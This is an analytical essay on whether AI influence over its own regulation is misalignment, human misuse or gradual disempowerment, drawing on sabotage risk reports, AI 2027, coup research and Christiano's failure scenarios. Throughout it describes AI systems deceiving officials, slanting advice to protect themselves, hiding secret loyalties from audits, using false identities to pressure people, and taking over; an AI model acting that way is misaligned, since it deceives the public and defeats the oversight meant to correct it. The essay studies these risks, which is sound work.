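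For pathways that require few actions, such as leaking a company's secrets, the pilot report treats a model's lack of a consistent goal as only moderately reassuring, because the model might still misbehave in a few unusual situations. Anthropic also expects goals like self-preservation to be most salient to a model when it works inside an AI company. They would seem to be salient, too, in an office that writes rules on when to retrain or shut down models. But many more people usually have to review a law than a draft, and some of them will be hostile to it.

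The latest report, from August 2026, keeps the pathway under the name "undermining decisions within major governments". Anthropic argues there that people outside the company use its models less than its own staff do, and more conservatively, which lowers the risk in governments. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That estimate covers all the pathways together, so the change does not necessarily mean Anthropic became more worried about this one.

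METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to unredacted material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. METR was checking the company's argument, which is a more limited task than building an independent one. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would improve some parts. METR's own assessment across four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, concerns AI agents working inside those companies, so it is at most indirect evidence about governments.

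Anthropic's classification supports the view that AI influence on AI governance is a form of misalignment, with two qualifications. First, the pilot report describes its "pathways" as intermediate outcomes, none of which directly causes mass casualties. In the company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) from February, Anthropic prioritizes versions of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of some other global catastrophe by, for example, half. It reasons that the expected harm from such sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. If sabotage raised the chance of a catastrophe from 2 to 3 percent, say, it would account for the additional percentage point. Anthropic therefore treats sabotage as a risk factor, even though its cause is misalignment.

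The second qualification is that these reports exclude threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. They therefore don't cover Case B, where the developer trained the assistant to favour self-testing. The exclusion is not absolute, because the February report on Opus 4.6 also considers the possibility that an adversary plants a hidden behaviour in a model that a government uses. Such a model would be misaligned because somebody had misused its training. Anthropic thinks this attack is unlikely to succeed, but has difficulty ruling it out because it sees little of how governments use its models.

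A model could also affect the rules it works under from inside an AI company, where most of Anthropic's other pathways are set. Anthropic describes how a model could subtly misrepresent research results until the company trusts a safeguard too much, then exploit that safeguard. This is closer to an AI system weakening its own oversight than anything in the government pathway is. Anthropic also expects a substantial fraction of the total risk from sabotage to come from its internal use of its models.

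### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario that follows this kind of influence to a catastrophe. OpenBrain, a fictional company, relies on an AI system, Agent-4, for most of its research. Evidence emerges that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings.

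In one of them, the committee decides to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 advises leaders in the company and the government, who give it more autonomy because its advice is so useful. When conflict with China threatens, the American and Chinese AI systems help negotiate an arms-control agreement and design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 serves the AI systems that designed it, though the two governments believe it will restrain both sides. As it takes over both countries' resources and armed forces, people lose the ability to stop it. It later kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

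The influence over oversight comes in the middle of this chain. Agent-4 gets its goals from training, before any treaty exists, and weapons later cause the deaths. The treaty matters because it removes, with their consent, the last people who could have intervened.

In the other ending, the committee slows down and the company builds a successor whose reasoning people can follow. AI systems again advise leaders and negotiate with China, and the misaligned Chinese system secretly shapes the treaty against its own country's interests. But the American system is aligned, and humanity survives. The endings differ because of alignment, much as the misaligned power-seeking view would predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote both endings, so the contrast illustrates the view but is not evidence for it.

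### What test agents have done

There is some evidence that AI agents will use the means that such power-seeking would require. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in its tests had taken unauthorized actions, including using false identities to pressure a human decision-maker.

This matters for AI governance because many channels of influence go through a person who has to approve something. An agent that invents people to put pressure on a decision-maker could, without any new political skill, use the same method in a public consultation, for instance by submitting comments from citizens who do not exist. The result also makes it harder to dismiss case A on the grounds that AI systems deceive people only when told to.

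The evidence does not show that the agents had political aims. An agent may deceive someone because it needs that person's approval to complete its task, and lose interest once the task is over. Case A requires an agent that cares about a rule because of how the rule would affect it later. Agents in a test may also behave differently from an assistant in a government office, particularly where the testers have removed a model's usual safeguards. The evidence therefore gives more support to Carlsmith's claim that AI systems could seek power in unintended ways than to the idea that they would choose regulation as a target.

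### Where the view fits

The misaligned power-seeking view offers a good explanation of why the assistant in case A inflated the cost of outside testing and concealed this. It also makes a prediction that could, at least in principle, distinguish a hidden aim from an accidental slant. An assistant protecting itself should slant its advice on rules that affect it, such as those on AI testing, retraining and shutdown, but would have no reason to slant its advice on testing medicines. It might also give more balanced advice when it believed someone was checking. An assistant that had merely absorbed the idea that outside testing is slow and expensive would probably show a similar slant when advising on other industries, whether or not it believed anyone was checking.

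Case C, the accidental slant, is harder to explain as power-seeking. The instrumental argument requires a goal that the weaker rule would serve, and the assistant has no such goal. It would have leaned the other way if its training text had, even if that had led to strict testing of its own successors.

One could still call this misalignment, since nobody wanted the slant. Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour more narrowly, as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Whether case C qualifies depends on what produced the slant. If the assistant repeated its sources' complaints about testing because training had rewarded it for sounding like those sources, the problem would lie in its objective, and this would be something like specification gaming. If it was trying to give accurate advice but misestimated the cost, it simply made an error. Hadshar reports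 a similar disagreement about language models' false statements, which some would call specification gaming and others a failure of capability.

Anthropic's own definitions also leave it unclear whether case C is included. Its February 2026 reports define sabotage to include a model altering the results of safety research "inadvertently", and mention innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause. That would probably cover case C if the consequences were serious enough. But the Opus 4.6 report's description of the government pathway requires a model to use its position to further its own interests, which excludes case C. Anthropic's April summary of the threat for Claude Mythos Preview drops the word "inadvertently". The pilot report is narrower still. It leaves out sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although an assistant that agreed with a minister's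 dislike of regulation in order to please them could clearly affect a rule.

The broad sense of misalignment is useful in practice because it makes the slant something for the developer to look for and correct. But it loses most of the information that the power-seeking view provided. In case A, calling the assistant misaligned implies that it has a goal, will probably resist discovery, and may try again with the next rule, whereas in case C it means only that the advice was not what people wanted. To explain why that advice became a rule, one would also have to mention how overworked the staff were. Paul Christiano has described scenarios in which people lose control without any AI system seeking power, and case C is closer to those.

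The view therefore correctly describes some AI influence on AI governance, but not all of it. How much it covers depends on how many real cases resemble case A, and there is no confirmed case of an AI system skewing a rule to protect its own goals.

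## The view that it is people using AI to gain power over the rules

Companies and governments have often skewed rules in their own favour, and on another view of AI influence on AI governance, they remain the actors to watch. The AI system is obedient, and it slants a policy paper or writes a thousand letters to a regulator because somebody wanted that done. The danger is then misuse. If a small group of people uses AI this way to gain control that others can no longer check, it is also power concentration.

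This view avoids some difficulties of the previous one. A misaligned system might be out of use before the law it influenced took effect, but the company that built it will probably still exist. The company's goal is also easy to explain, since companies commonly want to avoid expensive rules and often say so publicly.

### Coups with few conspirators

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, goes furthest in developing the idea that people could use AI to seize power. Anyone trying to take over a state has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. AI that could do their jobs would remove this important check on power.

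Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of government might openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company might train systems to be secretly loyal to him, so that they pass the government's tests, go into service and later act on his behalf. Or a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI that companies use internally, describes a similar scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and, without proper oversight, begin using it to consolidate power. The primer distinguishes this from an unintentional seizure of power, which could happen without anyone plotting it.

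Most of these steps concern state power in general. An army of obedient robots would be dangerous whatever the country's rules on AI testing. AI governance is an obstacle early on, because audits could expose an AI's secret loyalty, and rules requiring a company to share or disclose what it has could end a plotter's sole access. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and more government oversight of AI projects. A plotter would presumably want to weaken both, although this is an inference from their argument.

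Later on, a group that already has some power could write rules to keep it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that leading countries or companies could use temporary influence to solidify their power by shaping national and international regulation. The paper mentions this alongside filing patents on an unprecedented scale, so the point is about regulation in general, but rules on who may train powerful models would be an obvious target.

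The regulator's decision in the earlier example would belong to the early stage, since outside testers might find a secret loyalty. But a company that only wanted to save money would push for the same weak rule as a company planning a coup. The rule could then help a plotter who had no part in pushing for it.

A successful coup would leave a few people firmly in control, so it would be a lasting loss of human control only in the sense that almost everyone else had lost it. It seems reasonable to count that as a catastrophe, but AI influence on the testing rule would still be a risk factor for it, because the rule only makes the coup easier.

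### Whether anyone would find a hidden loyalty

Early evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are hard to detect with black-box methods, which examine a model's behaviour without looking inside it. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers tested these methods on models of three sizes that they had deliberately built with secret loyalties. Detection improved when auditors knew whose interests the model served, but it remained low overall. Monitoring the training data worked much better and reliably identified the examples that had planted the loyalty.

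Unlike most auditors, a regulator checking its assistant for a secret loyalty would know whom to suspect, because the company that makes the assistant is the most likely beneficiary. But that company also holds the training data, so the regulator would depend on it for the most effective check. The experiment suggests that the regulator might have trouble detecting a secret loyalty, not that any company has built an assistant with one.

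Hidden loyalties also make it harder to separate misuse from misalignment. A comment on the LessWrong post of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to carry it out, and could not easily use people to control the AI at the same time. Misaligned systems could then easily take power for themselves. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand over the power it had seized, that would be some evidence that alignment was working.

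Something similar could happen on a small scale in case B, where the developer trained its assistant to favour self-testing. The developer wants to save money, but the resulting rule would also protect any later model with a hidden aim. Misalignment could then cause a catastrophe because of a weak rule that misuse had produced.

### Industry influence without AI as the agent

Most attempts to influence a testing rule would be much less dramatic than a coup. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Lobbying that leads to a good rule is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that companies like but did nothing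 to bring about.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. None worked at a company developing general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, interviewees named agenda-setting as an important way for industry to influence policy. For example, companies might steer a discussion towards some risks and away from others, or present their own voluntary policies as the natural model for a law. Interviewees named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and "information management", which includes withholding information from regulators as well as misleading them, in 9.

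The sample was small and not random. The interviewer also showed people a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The counts measure what informed outsiders consider important, which may differ from what changes policy. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues caution against drawing that conclusion from their work.

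In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) developed a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political donations, hyping technologies and disregarding existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 of these at random from a collection of articles on regulation and capture that experts had compiled. The other 75 were a sample of Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

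This number is less reliable than it looks. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences through discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories.

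Some of the mechanisms are also only loosely related to influencing rules. Many of the instances involved companies breaking or reinterpreting laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, but a company that ignores a copyright law has not necessarily changed it. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure the extent of capture or the mechanisms' effect on regulation. In Wei and colleagues' terms, they counted possible means of capture without establishing the outcomes. Birhane and colleagues still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which may be right but does not follow from the counts.

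In both studies, companies exert influence through people, money and public argument. Neither study tests whether AI makes them better at it, but both show that the motive and the channels already exist, and this view depends mostly on those. AI might help companies use these channels. For example, it could make it much easier to deliberately overload a regulator with information, though only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed information overload.

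An AI assistant would also change how officials obtain expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know that they lack technical knowledge and seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. An official who asks a company's assistant about a rule for that company is also getting expertise from an interested party, but she may not think of it that way, whereas she would know who was paying a lobbyist.

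Capture can make rules stricter as well as weaker. In the classic economic account, established companies support strict regulation because it keeps out new competitors, and *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who regulate hastily may invite capture. Only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviewees discussed AI companies using policy to affect competition, and one of those three thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the interviewees were more worried about weak rules or none.

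This suggests a way to tell case B from case A, where the assistant had a hidden aim of its own. An assistant that serves its developer would likely favour whichever rule suits the developer, including a strict one that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. An assistant with a hidden aim of avoiding scrutiny would likely oppose outside testing even if the developer would profit from it. But when the developer also wants less testing, as in the regulator's example, the advice would look the same in both cases.

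### When a lobbyist's tool becomes a source of influence

So far, a person has always decided what the AI should argue for, but Nay doubts that this will remain true of lobbying. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) argues that firms have an incentive to keep reducing human oversight, because automation costs less and lets a campaign redraft its letters quickly enough to keep up with public debate. At first, AI helps lobbyists with a small part of their daily work. Later it might assess policy ideas and write to agencies and congressional staff with very little human review.

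This could produce the slow drift in policy that Nay worries about, even if no AI seeks power. People would have decided to automate the lobbying without anyone choosing the policies that resulted.

Nay tested whether a model from late 2022 could judge if a bill was relevant to a company. It was right in 75.1 percent of 485 cases, barely better than the 70.9 percent it would have scored by always answering "no." The model also wrote a sample letter for a pharmaceutical company about a bill on drug prices. The letter warmly supported the bill, and Nay thought it failed to argue for changes that suited the company.

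He also told the model that the company generally did not want regulation and sought to maximise its profits, and that the letter should give broader reasons for its proposals while concealing the real one. The new letter asked the government to consider the cost of research, development and marketing when negotiating prices, which was much closer to what one would expect from the company's lobbyist.

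The revised letter supports the view that people are the source of the influence, because Nay supplied the self-interest and the concealment. The original letter supports this view less well. If a company had sent that letter unread, the company would have been lobbying for a law it probably disliked, and the position would have come from the model's default behavior. The model wrote a polite letter of support when its instructions allowed one, but it was not seeking power.

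Nay asks where to draw the line between human-driven and AI-driven influence but leaves the question open. It seems reasonable to call a model that lobbies for a company a separate source of influence if replacing it, with the company's instructions unchanged, would lead to lobbying for a different rule, and nobody at the company would notice the difference and correct it. A different rule isn't enough by itself, because two human lobbyists with the same client would also ask for different amendments.

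By this test, having a person approve every letter may not be enough. Someone who approves forty fluent letters a day will probably catch a wrong name or date, but may not ask whether the company holds the position in the third paragraph. But a company that rarely reads individual letters could still be in control if it regularly checked which policies they supported.

This kind of drift would be particularly hard to notice in lobbying on AI rules. Suppose an AI company's policy staff use its own model to answer public consultations, and the model has an accidental slant against outside testing, as in case C. The company's submissions would then oppose testing more strongly than anyone had decided they should. The company would have little reason to complain about a slant in its favour, unlike a drug company whose letter argued against its interests.

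Nay also sees a benefit in cheaper lobbying, because nonprofits and individual citizens might be able to afford more of it, which could offset some of industry's advantage. But cheaper lobbying would not necessarily correct a slant in the model, particularly if the nonprofits used the same model.

### Case B and a slant that nobody corrects

The view that people are responsible works best for case B. The developer's aim explains why the assistant was slanted and in which direction. If the weaker rule was against the public interest, the case also meets Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, because the assistant was a means of giving regulators misleading information. The danger fails the removal test because it would disappear if nobody misused AI. AI still adds something to ordinary lobbying, because the regulator's six staff would probably have been more sceptical of a paper with the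 company's name on it.

A mixed case is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant's slant towards self-testing began by accident, but the developer's testers noticed before the sale that it overstated the cost of outside testing. Two engineers could have corrected this in a month. The company, which stood to gain from the slant, fixed other faults but left this one alone and did not tell the regulator about it.

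Calling the slant an accident describes how it began but leaves out what the company did afterwards. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture is more helpful because it covers information management, which includes withholding information. The company had not tried to influence anyone before the testers noticed the slant. Once it knew about the slant and sold the assistant without a warning, its silence became a form of influence, although the assistant had not changed.

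Whether this was misuse depends on why the company left the slant alone. If it did so because it wanted the weaker rule, the case differs little from case B, since choosing to keep a useful fault is about as deliberate as creating one. If managers had a list of 200 faults and honestly thought this one was minor, they were careless, perhaps reckless. If the company had never run the test, it may have been negligent, but it could not have intended to keep a slant it did not know about.

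An investigator who doesn't know what the managers intended could look at which slants the company corrected. A company that quickly corrects its assistant for exaggerating the risks of AI, but not for understating them, is selecting for favourable advice, whereas a merely careless company should leave faults in both directions. Over enough versions, this selection could produce much the same assistant as in case B without anyone giving the instruction.

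Intent and negligence need different labels partly because they lead to different expectations. A company that wants the slant has a reason to hide it from auditors, and may turn to ordinary lobbyists if somebody removes it. A negligent company didn't plan its slant, so the slant should be easier to find, and requiring tests for slants might solve the problem. Intent is also harder to prove, because an investigator would need to know what people at the company knew and wanted, perhaps from internal messages or training data, while for negligence it would be enough to show that a competent developer would have checked.

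Calling both of them misuse would also make the removal test much less useful. If misuse included every failure to check, then in a world without misuse, developers would have found and fixed every slant they reasonably could. Few dangers of this kind would remain, but only because the definition had excluded them. Under the narrower definition, which requires deliberate harm, the negligent version of the mixed case is not misuse. If the assistant was also intent-aligned, as it could be in case C, the danger passes the removal test.

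## The view that it can happen with nobody seeking power

Case C, the accidental slant, does not come from a scheming AI system or a self-interested company. Some researchers think that much larger losses of control could happen in a similar way. People would hand more of the work of government to AI because it is quick and cheap. Each decision would be reasonable, but after some years the rules would no longer reflect what people want, and an investigator might find no one to blame.

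### How a state could drift away from its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops this argument in the most detail. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests, if imperfectly. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. They also need people to do the work, which gives people influence without their having to think about it. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI did most of the work, people would lose this influence, and their votes and purchases would probably count for less too.

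A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to educate people and, in many countries, to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The same might happen under a government that lived on taxes from AI companies' profits.

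The comparison with oil is suggestive, but it could overstate or understate the risk. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, presumably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. But every oil state so far has needed people to run its police and ministries, and Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that would not.

On this view, governments would adopt AI for ordinary reasons. It would make administration cheaper and more consistent, and a country that refused might fall behind its rivals. AI systems also don't take bribes or build up a personal following, at least if someone controls them successfully. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they might ask AI what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the law is. Oversight boards would still meet, but if the AI's reasoning was too complex for their members to follow, they would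 need more AI to review it.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might enjoy less crime and better public services while having less and less say over how the state works. In absolute disempowerment, people could not understand the law without AI's help, and the state might come to treat human involvement as a source of error or a security risk.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as easily as they correct it. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. A remedy in one of these areas can also move the problem to another. If AI puts people out of work and the state pays them an income, they are less exposed to the economy but more dependent on the state, just when the state needs them less.

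Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift could happen without any AI system seeking power, even while each system successfully pursues the goals that people set for it. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, which critics including Tom Davidson have disputed. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on history and incentives. They suggest ways to measure how much influence people have lost, such as tracking AI's role in making policy, but do not carry out the measurements.

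The paper claims that a society could become misaligned even if its AI systems did what their designers intended. This is closer to opposing than supporting the view that AI influence on government is a form of misalignment. Someone skimming the paper could miss this, because it also calls an economy or a state "misaligned" when it stops serving people.

### The same drift in the rules for AI

Kulveit and colleagues write about states in general and say little about AI regulation, but they make two directly relevant points. The first is that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits. The second is that employers must comply with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes when they hire people, but face few comparable costs when they use AI. Together these points suggest a feedback loop. Weak rules make AI cheaper relative to human workers,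 so employers use more of it. AI companies then earn more and can spend more on keeping the rules weak.

Their argument is about advice, and applying it to AI governance takes more inference. Suppose a rule requires developers to retest a model after any "substantial change". One retrains its model on new data and asks an AI assistant whether that counts. The regulator's staff ask their own assistant, and when the dispute reaches court, so does the judge's clerk. If all three assistants learned from similar text, they may well agree that it doesn't count. The duty to test then shrinks, although nobody has amended the rule, held a vote or consulted the public.

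Tax revenue could have a similar effect. A government that collected a large share of its income from AI companies would hesitate to delay their next model, much as an oil state is reluctant to limit drilling. Culture might matter too, because people who depend on an assistant at work, or think of one as a friend, might oppose a rule that would restrict it or take it away. Their opposition would be sincere, and officials in a democracy ought to take it into account, so it is hard to say when this sort of influence becomes a failure of governance and when it is simply public opinion.

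These effects would arrive at different times. A state could become dependent on AI revenue only after AI had replaced a great deal of human labour, but officials can already ask an AI assistant about the law. AI advice would therefore affect AI governance first. It is also the effect that people are best placed to reverse, since they still pay the taxes and staff the ministries.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

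Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the usual picture of AI catastrophe is too narrow because it leaves out gradual catastrophes. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event leads to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The standard example is a superintelligent system pursuing a harmful goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, making society less resilient, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

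She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society survives each of these problems separately. Then blackouts hit billions of people and financial markets collapse. People have stopped trusting one another and their institutions, so they cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

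Kasirzadeh notes that regulation helps to direct AI research and use, while AI is changing the political processes that produce regulation. She does not develop this into a scenario about the rules for AI itself, but her account leaves room for one. For example, slanted advice from AI could leave household devices without a security standard, and the attacks that followed might leave people too distrustful to agree on one. No single weak rule would cause the collapse by itself. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI influence on AI governance therefore looks like one contributor among many, which is a reason not to give it its own category.

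Another difference is that Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that everyone can see, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could end in apparent prosperity, with the economy growing and people still voting. This matters for AI governance because after a visible collapse, people would at least know that the rules had failed.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived and recovered from earlier collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic does show that a shock can spread fast, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less likely than the decisive one, but accepts that it needs more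 support and proposes testing it with computer simulations.

### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two kinds of failure, and only one requires AI systems that seek influence. The other arises because machine learning works best on goals that people can measure easily over a short time. It will therefore do more to help people persuade voters than to help voters decide whom to choose, and it will be better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime.

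For a while, people notice these gaps and improve the measures. Eventually that job also becomes too complicated for them, and they hand it to systems that also pursue something easy to measure. Christiano expects companies to end up pursuing profit by, among other things, capturing regulators. Lawmakers may pass a law because it seems to address a real problem, when it actually makes the problem harder to see. A country that tried to stop the process would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer for a time.

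This could easily happen to rules on AI. Suppose a ministry judges its AI safety law by the number of incidents that companies report, and asks an AI assistant how to reduce that number. The quickest way is to define "incident" more narrowly. An assistant could recommend this without any goal about how strictly the law treats AI, and it might give the same advice about reports of food poisoning. But under the narrower definition, the ministry would miss some of the incidents that could have shown its law was failing.

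The half about influence-seeking is closer to case A, the hidden aim. Training searches through many possible behaviors and keeps those that perform well. A system that sought influence would perform well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. At first they would try to be useful and look harmless. One of his examples is a system that makes "apparently-reasonable policy recommendations" so that more people will consult it.

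Later, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, so many automated systems might fail at once that people could not recover. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which leaders discover that they no longer control their bureaucracy or army, although nobody has removed them from office.

The argument about measurement supports the claim that AI could distort its own regulation without seeking power, but not that it could do so without misalignment, because Christiano presents both halves as what to expect if people fail to solve intent alignment. A system that tries to raise an official's reported satisfaction is not trying to do what the official wants, even if it has no ambitions of its own. If the removal test removes every misaligned system, it also removes this danger. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that the danger would remain.

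The boundary is not very clear even in the discussion under Christiano's essay. In a comment, Wei Dai raised the possibility of AI-driven propaganda powerful enough to drive everyone effectively insane. Christiano classed this as a separate problem from intent alignment, but Wei Dai thought it looked more like an extreme case of the measurement problem.

### A tilt that hides itself

The best argument for a separate category is that an assistant that gives slanted advice on AI may weaken the checks that would have exposed the slant. Society often discovers and responds to AI failures through rules on incident reports, outside tests, audits and the power to withdraw a model. Those checks still work when an assistant gives slanted advice on medicines, so somebody may eventually trace the bad advice to the assistant. In the regulator's case, the slant helped to defeat a rule that would have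 let in outside testers, who might have looked for exactly this fault in assistants that governments use.

Kulveit and colleagues come close to this argument when they warn that gradual disempowerment may subvert society's usual ways of correcting course. Several of the remedies they propose are rules on AI, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy and taxes on AI revenue. Slanted advice about AI rules could therefore weaken society's defences against losing influence in the economy and culture as well.

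The weakening could reinforce itself. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time, they lose some of their capacity to judge, until people no longer have the expertise or standing to contest AI's decisions. The paper is about a future around 2049, so it offers a mechanism rather than evidence that this is happening. The first step is familiar, though. An office that stops writing its own cost estimates will, after some years, have nobody who can judge one.

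Legislators who draw their own districts can similarly make it harder for voters to remove them, and some places have given the job to independent commissions for that reason. Gerrymandering has its own name and remedies because, unlike an ordinary bad law, it damages the means of removing bad lawmakers. It seems reasonable to treat AI influence on AI governance the same way, even if the underlying mechanism isn't new.

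The comparison with gerrymandering also suggests a limit to the argument. Voters in a gerrymandered district can still read in the newspaper about how it was drawn. Similarly, academics, journalists, rival companies and foreign governments could notice and question a slanted assistant even if regulators didn't. A serious accident would also attract attention whatever the reporting rules were. The argument is most convincing if these groups rely on the same few assistants or need information that only a strong rule would force companies to release.

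### A model with invented numbers

A simple model can show how much depends on whether people can still correct the rules. All its numbers are invented, so it is an illustration of the argument, not a prediction.

Let g be the share of dangerous AI incidents that the rules prevent. Officials revise the rules in cycles, perhaps once a year, and with sound advice they would eventually reach 0.9. In each cycle they notice and close a fraction c of the gap between 0.9 and the current level. Advice from AI pulls the other way. It lowers g by bw, where b is the tilt in the advice and w is how heavily officials rely on it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The value of g in the next cycle is then:

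g' = g + c(0.9 − g) − bw

The rules stop changing when correction exactly offsets the tilt, that is, when c(0.9 − g) = bw. Rearranging this gives the level at which g settles:

g = 0.9 − bw/c

If b = 0.05 and c = 0.3, then with light reliance (w = 0.2) the tilt lowers g by 0.01 in each cycle, and g settles at 0.87. With heavy reliance (w = 0.8), the tilt lowers g by 0.04 in each cycle, and g settles at 0.77. The rules are worse but still prevent most incidents. As the gap widens, officials correct a larger amount in each cycle, until their corrections equal the tilt.

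Suppose that relying on AI also weakens correction, because the people who would have spotted the problem have left or are asking the same assistant. Let c = 0.3(1 − w). This makes almost no difference when reliance is light, and g settles at 0.86, but when reliance is heavy, c falls to 0.06 and g settles at 0.23.

AI could also improve correction, for example by finding loopholes in a draft that tired officials missed. The last column of the table uses c = 0.3(1 + w) to represent this improvement.

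| Reliance on AI (w) | g if correction stays the same | g if reliance weakens correction | g if reliance improves correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

The tilt is the same in every column, so the result depends on what happens to correction. Doubling the tilt to 0.1 while holding c at 0.3 would lower g only to 0.63 under heavy reliance.

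When correction weakens, most of the damage comes at higher values of w. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers g by about 0.13, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers g by another 0.5. A government that reached w = 0.5 without much trouble might wrongly conclude that going further would be safe.

The early figures would not give much warning either. If reliance jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, then one cycle later g is 0.84 if correction has held up and 0.82 if it has weakened. Telling those values apart would take a very good measure of prevented incidents. After ten cycles the values are 0.77 and 0.57, but by then the people who could have investigated may have left.

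The model makes some pessimistic assumptions. It assumes the advice always favours weaker protection, whereas real advice might be too lax on some points and too strict on others. It also assumes that a rise in incidents does not make anyone try harder. In practice, disasters often lead to stricter rules, which would raise c just as g was falling. This response would not help if weak reporting rules had hidden the incidents, or if the first incident was too severe for anyone to learn from it.

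In the equation, a given tilt lowers g by the same amount whether it comes from a hidden aim, as in case A, a developer's design, as in case B, or an accident. The lost-correction argument therefore gives AI influence on AI governance a distinctive mechanism, but it doesn't establish whether the influence usually happens without anyone seeking power, or whether real assistants tilt their advice about AI at all. The second question has to be settled by experiment. If b is zero, g settles at 0.9 however much officials rely on AI, provided they keep some ability to correct mistakes.

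### Risk factor or catastrophe

Someone could accept all of this and still object that it describes a risk factor, because the incidents in the model, like the dangerous release in the regulator's case, come from other hazards. Without those hazards, nobody would die even if the rules were useless. Suppose ten dangerous incidents would happen without rules. When g falls from 0.86 to 0.23, about eight get through instead of one or two.

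The definition that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take from Toby Ord also covers anything that reduces humanity's ability to respond to an existential catastrophe, which fairly describes weak AI rules. They put corporate influence on government in this category. AI has helped make technology companies very powerful. If that gives them more lobbying power, or divides politicians over how to regulate them, governments may respond less well to every kind of existential risk.

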